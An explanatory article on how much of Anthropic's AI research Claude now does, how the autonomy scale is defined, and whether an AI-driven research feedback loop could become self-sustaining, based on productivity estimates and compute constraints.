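In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on AI doing AI research. It said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic used, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work has reached AL5, but more than 90 percent is at AL3 or above, which includes work that Claude and a person do together.

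Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used AI to help rate work that AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in this approach and that there is no standard method for comparing other laboratories with Anthropic. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up research by a quarter, if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

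Something like this has already happened with software. By Anthropic's count, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only some of its steps speed up. If review takes a fifth of the time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole process is only five times as fast.

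Estimates of how much AI helps overall are lower and depend mostly on people's own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do next. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, while models released in 2025 did so 50 percent of the time.

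Automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. Replacing people with AI therefore doesn't remove research's need for compute, and may well increase it.

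### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If better models speed up research, and research produces better models, progress might eventually accelerate with no more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built with the same method as the Rosetta Stone study. The condition is

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

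The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. At that value, research gets harder as methods improve, and keeping the same pace requires effort to grow as fast as efficiency. A unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, worth about 6.5 index points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Below that level, each improvement still helps produce the next, but progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

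To estimate the actual figure, they took Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI benefited engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

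Both numbers could easily be wrong. The 9 percent figure holds only if making staff four times as productive quadruples research effort, but staff are only one input. If they account for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution is 1, effort rises only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. If staff and compute are complements, the gain is smaller still. The threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, with research effort still tripling, it falls to between 7 and 8 percent. The loop would then sustain itself at a gain of 9 percent but not at 3 percent.

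So the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is uncertain. It may also be shrinking, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

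One experiment suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research soon yields little further progress. METR set agents to work on the nanoGPT speedrun and counted the cost of both the agents and their test runs. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 per 1 percent speedup. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress had almost levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result comes from one task and, for the agents, a single run, so it may not generalize to newer models or less well-explored problems.

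The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training depends on two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a program do the same calculation faster. They expect it to help less with designing new networks, where checking an idea properly can require training a large model.
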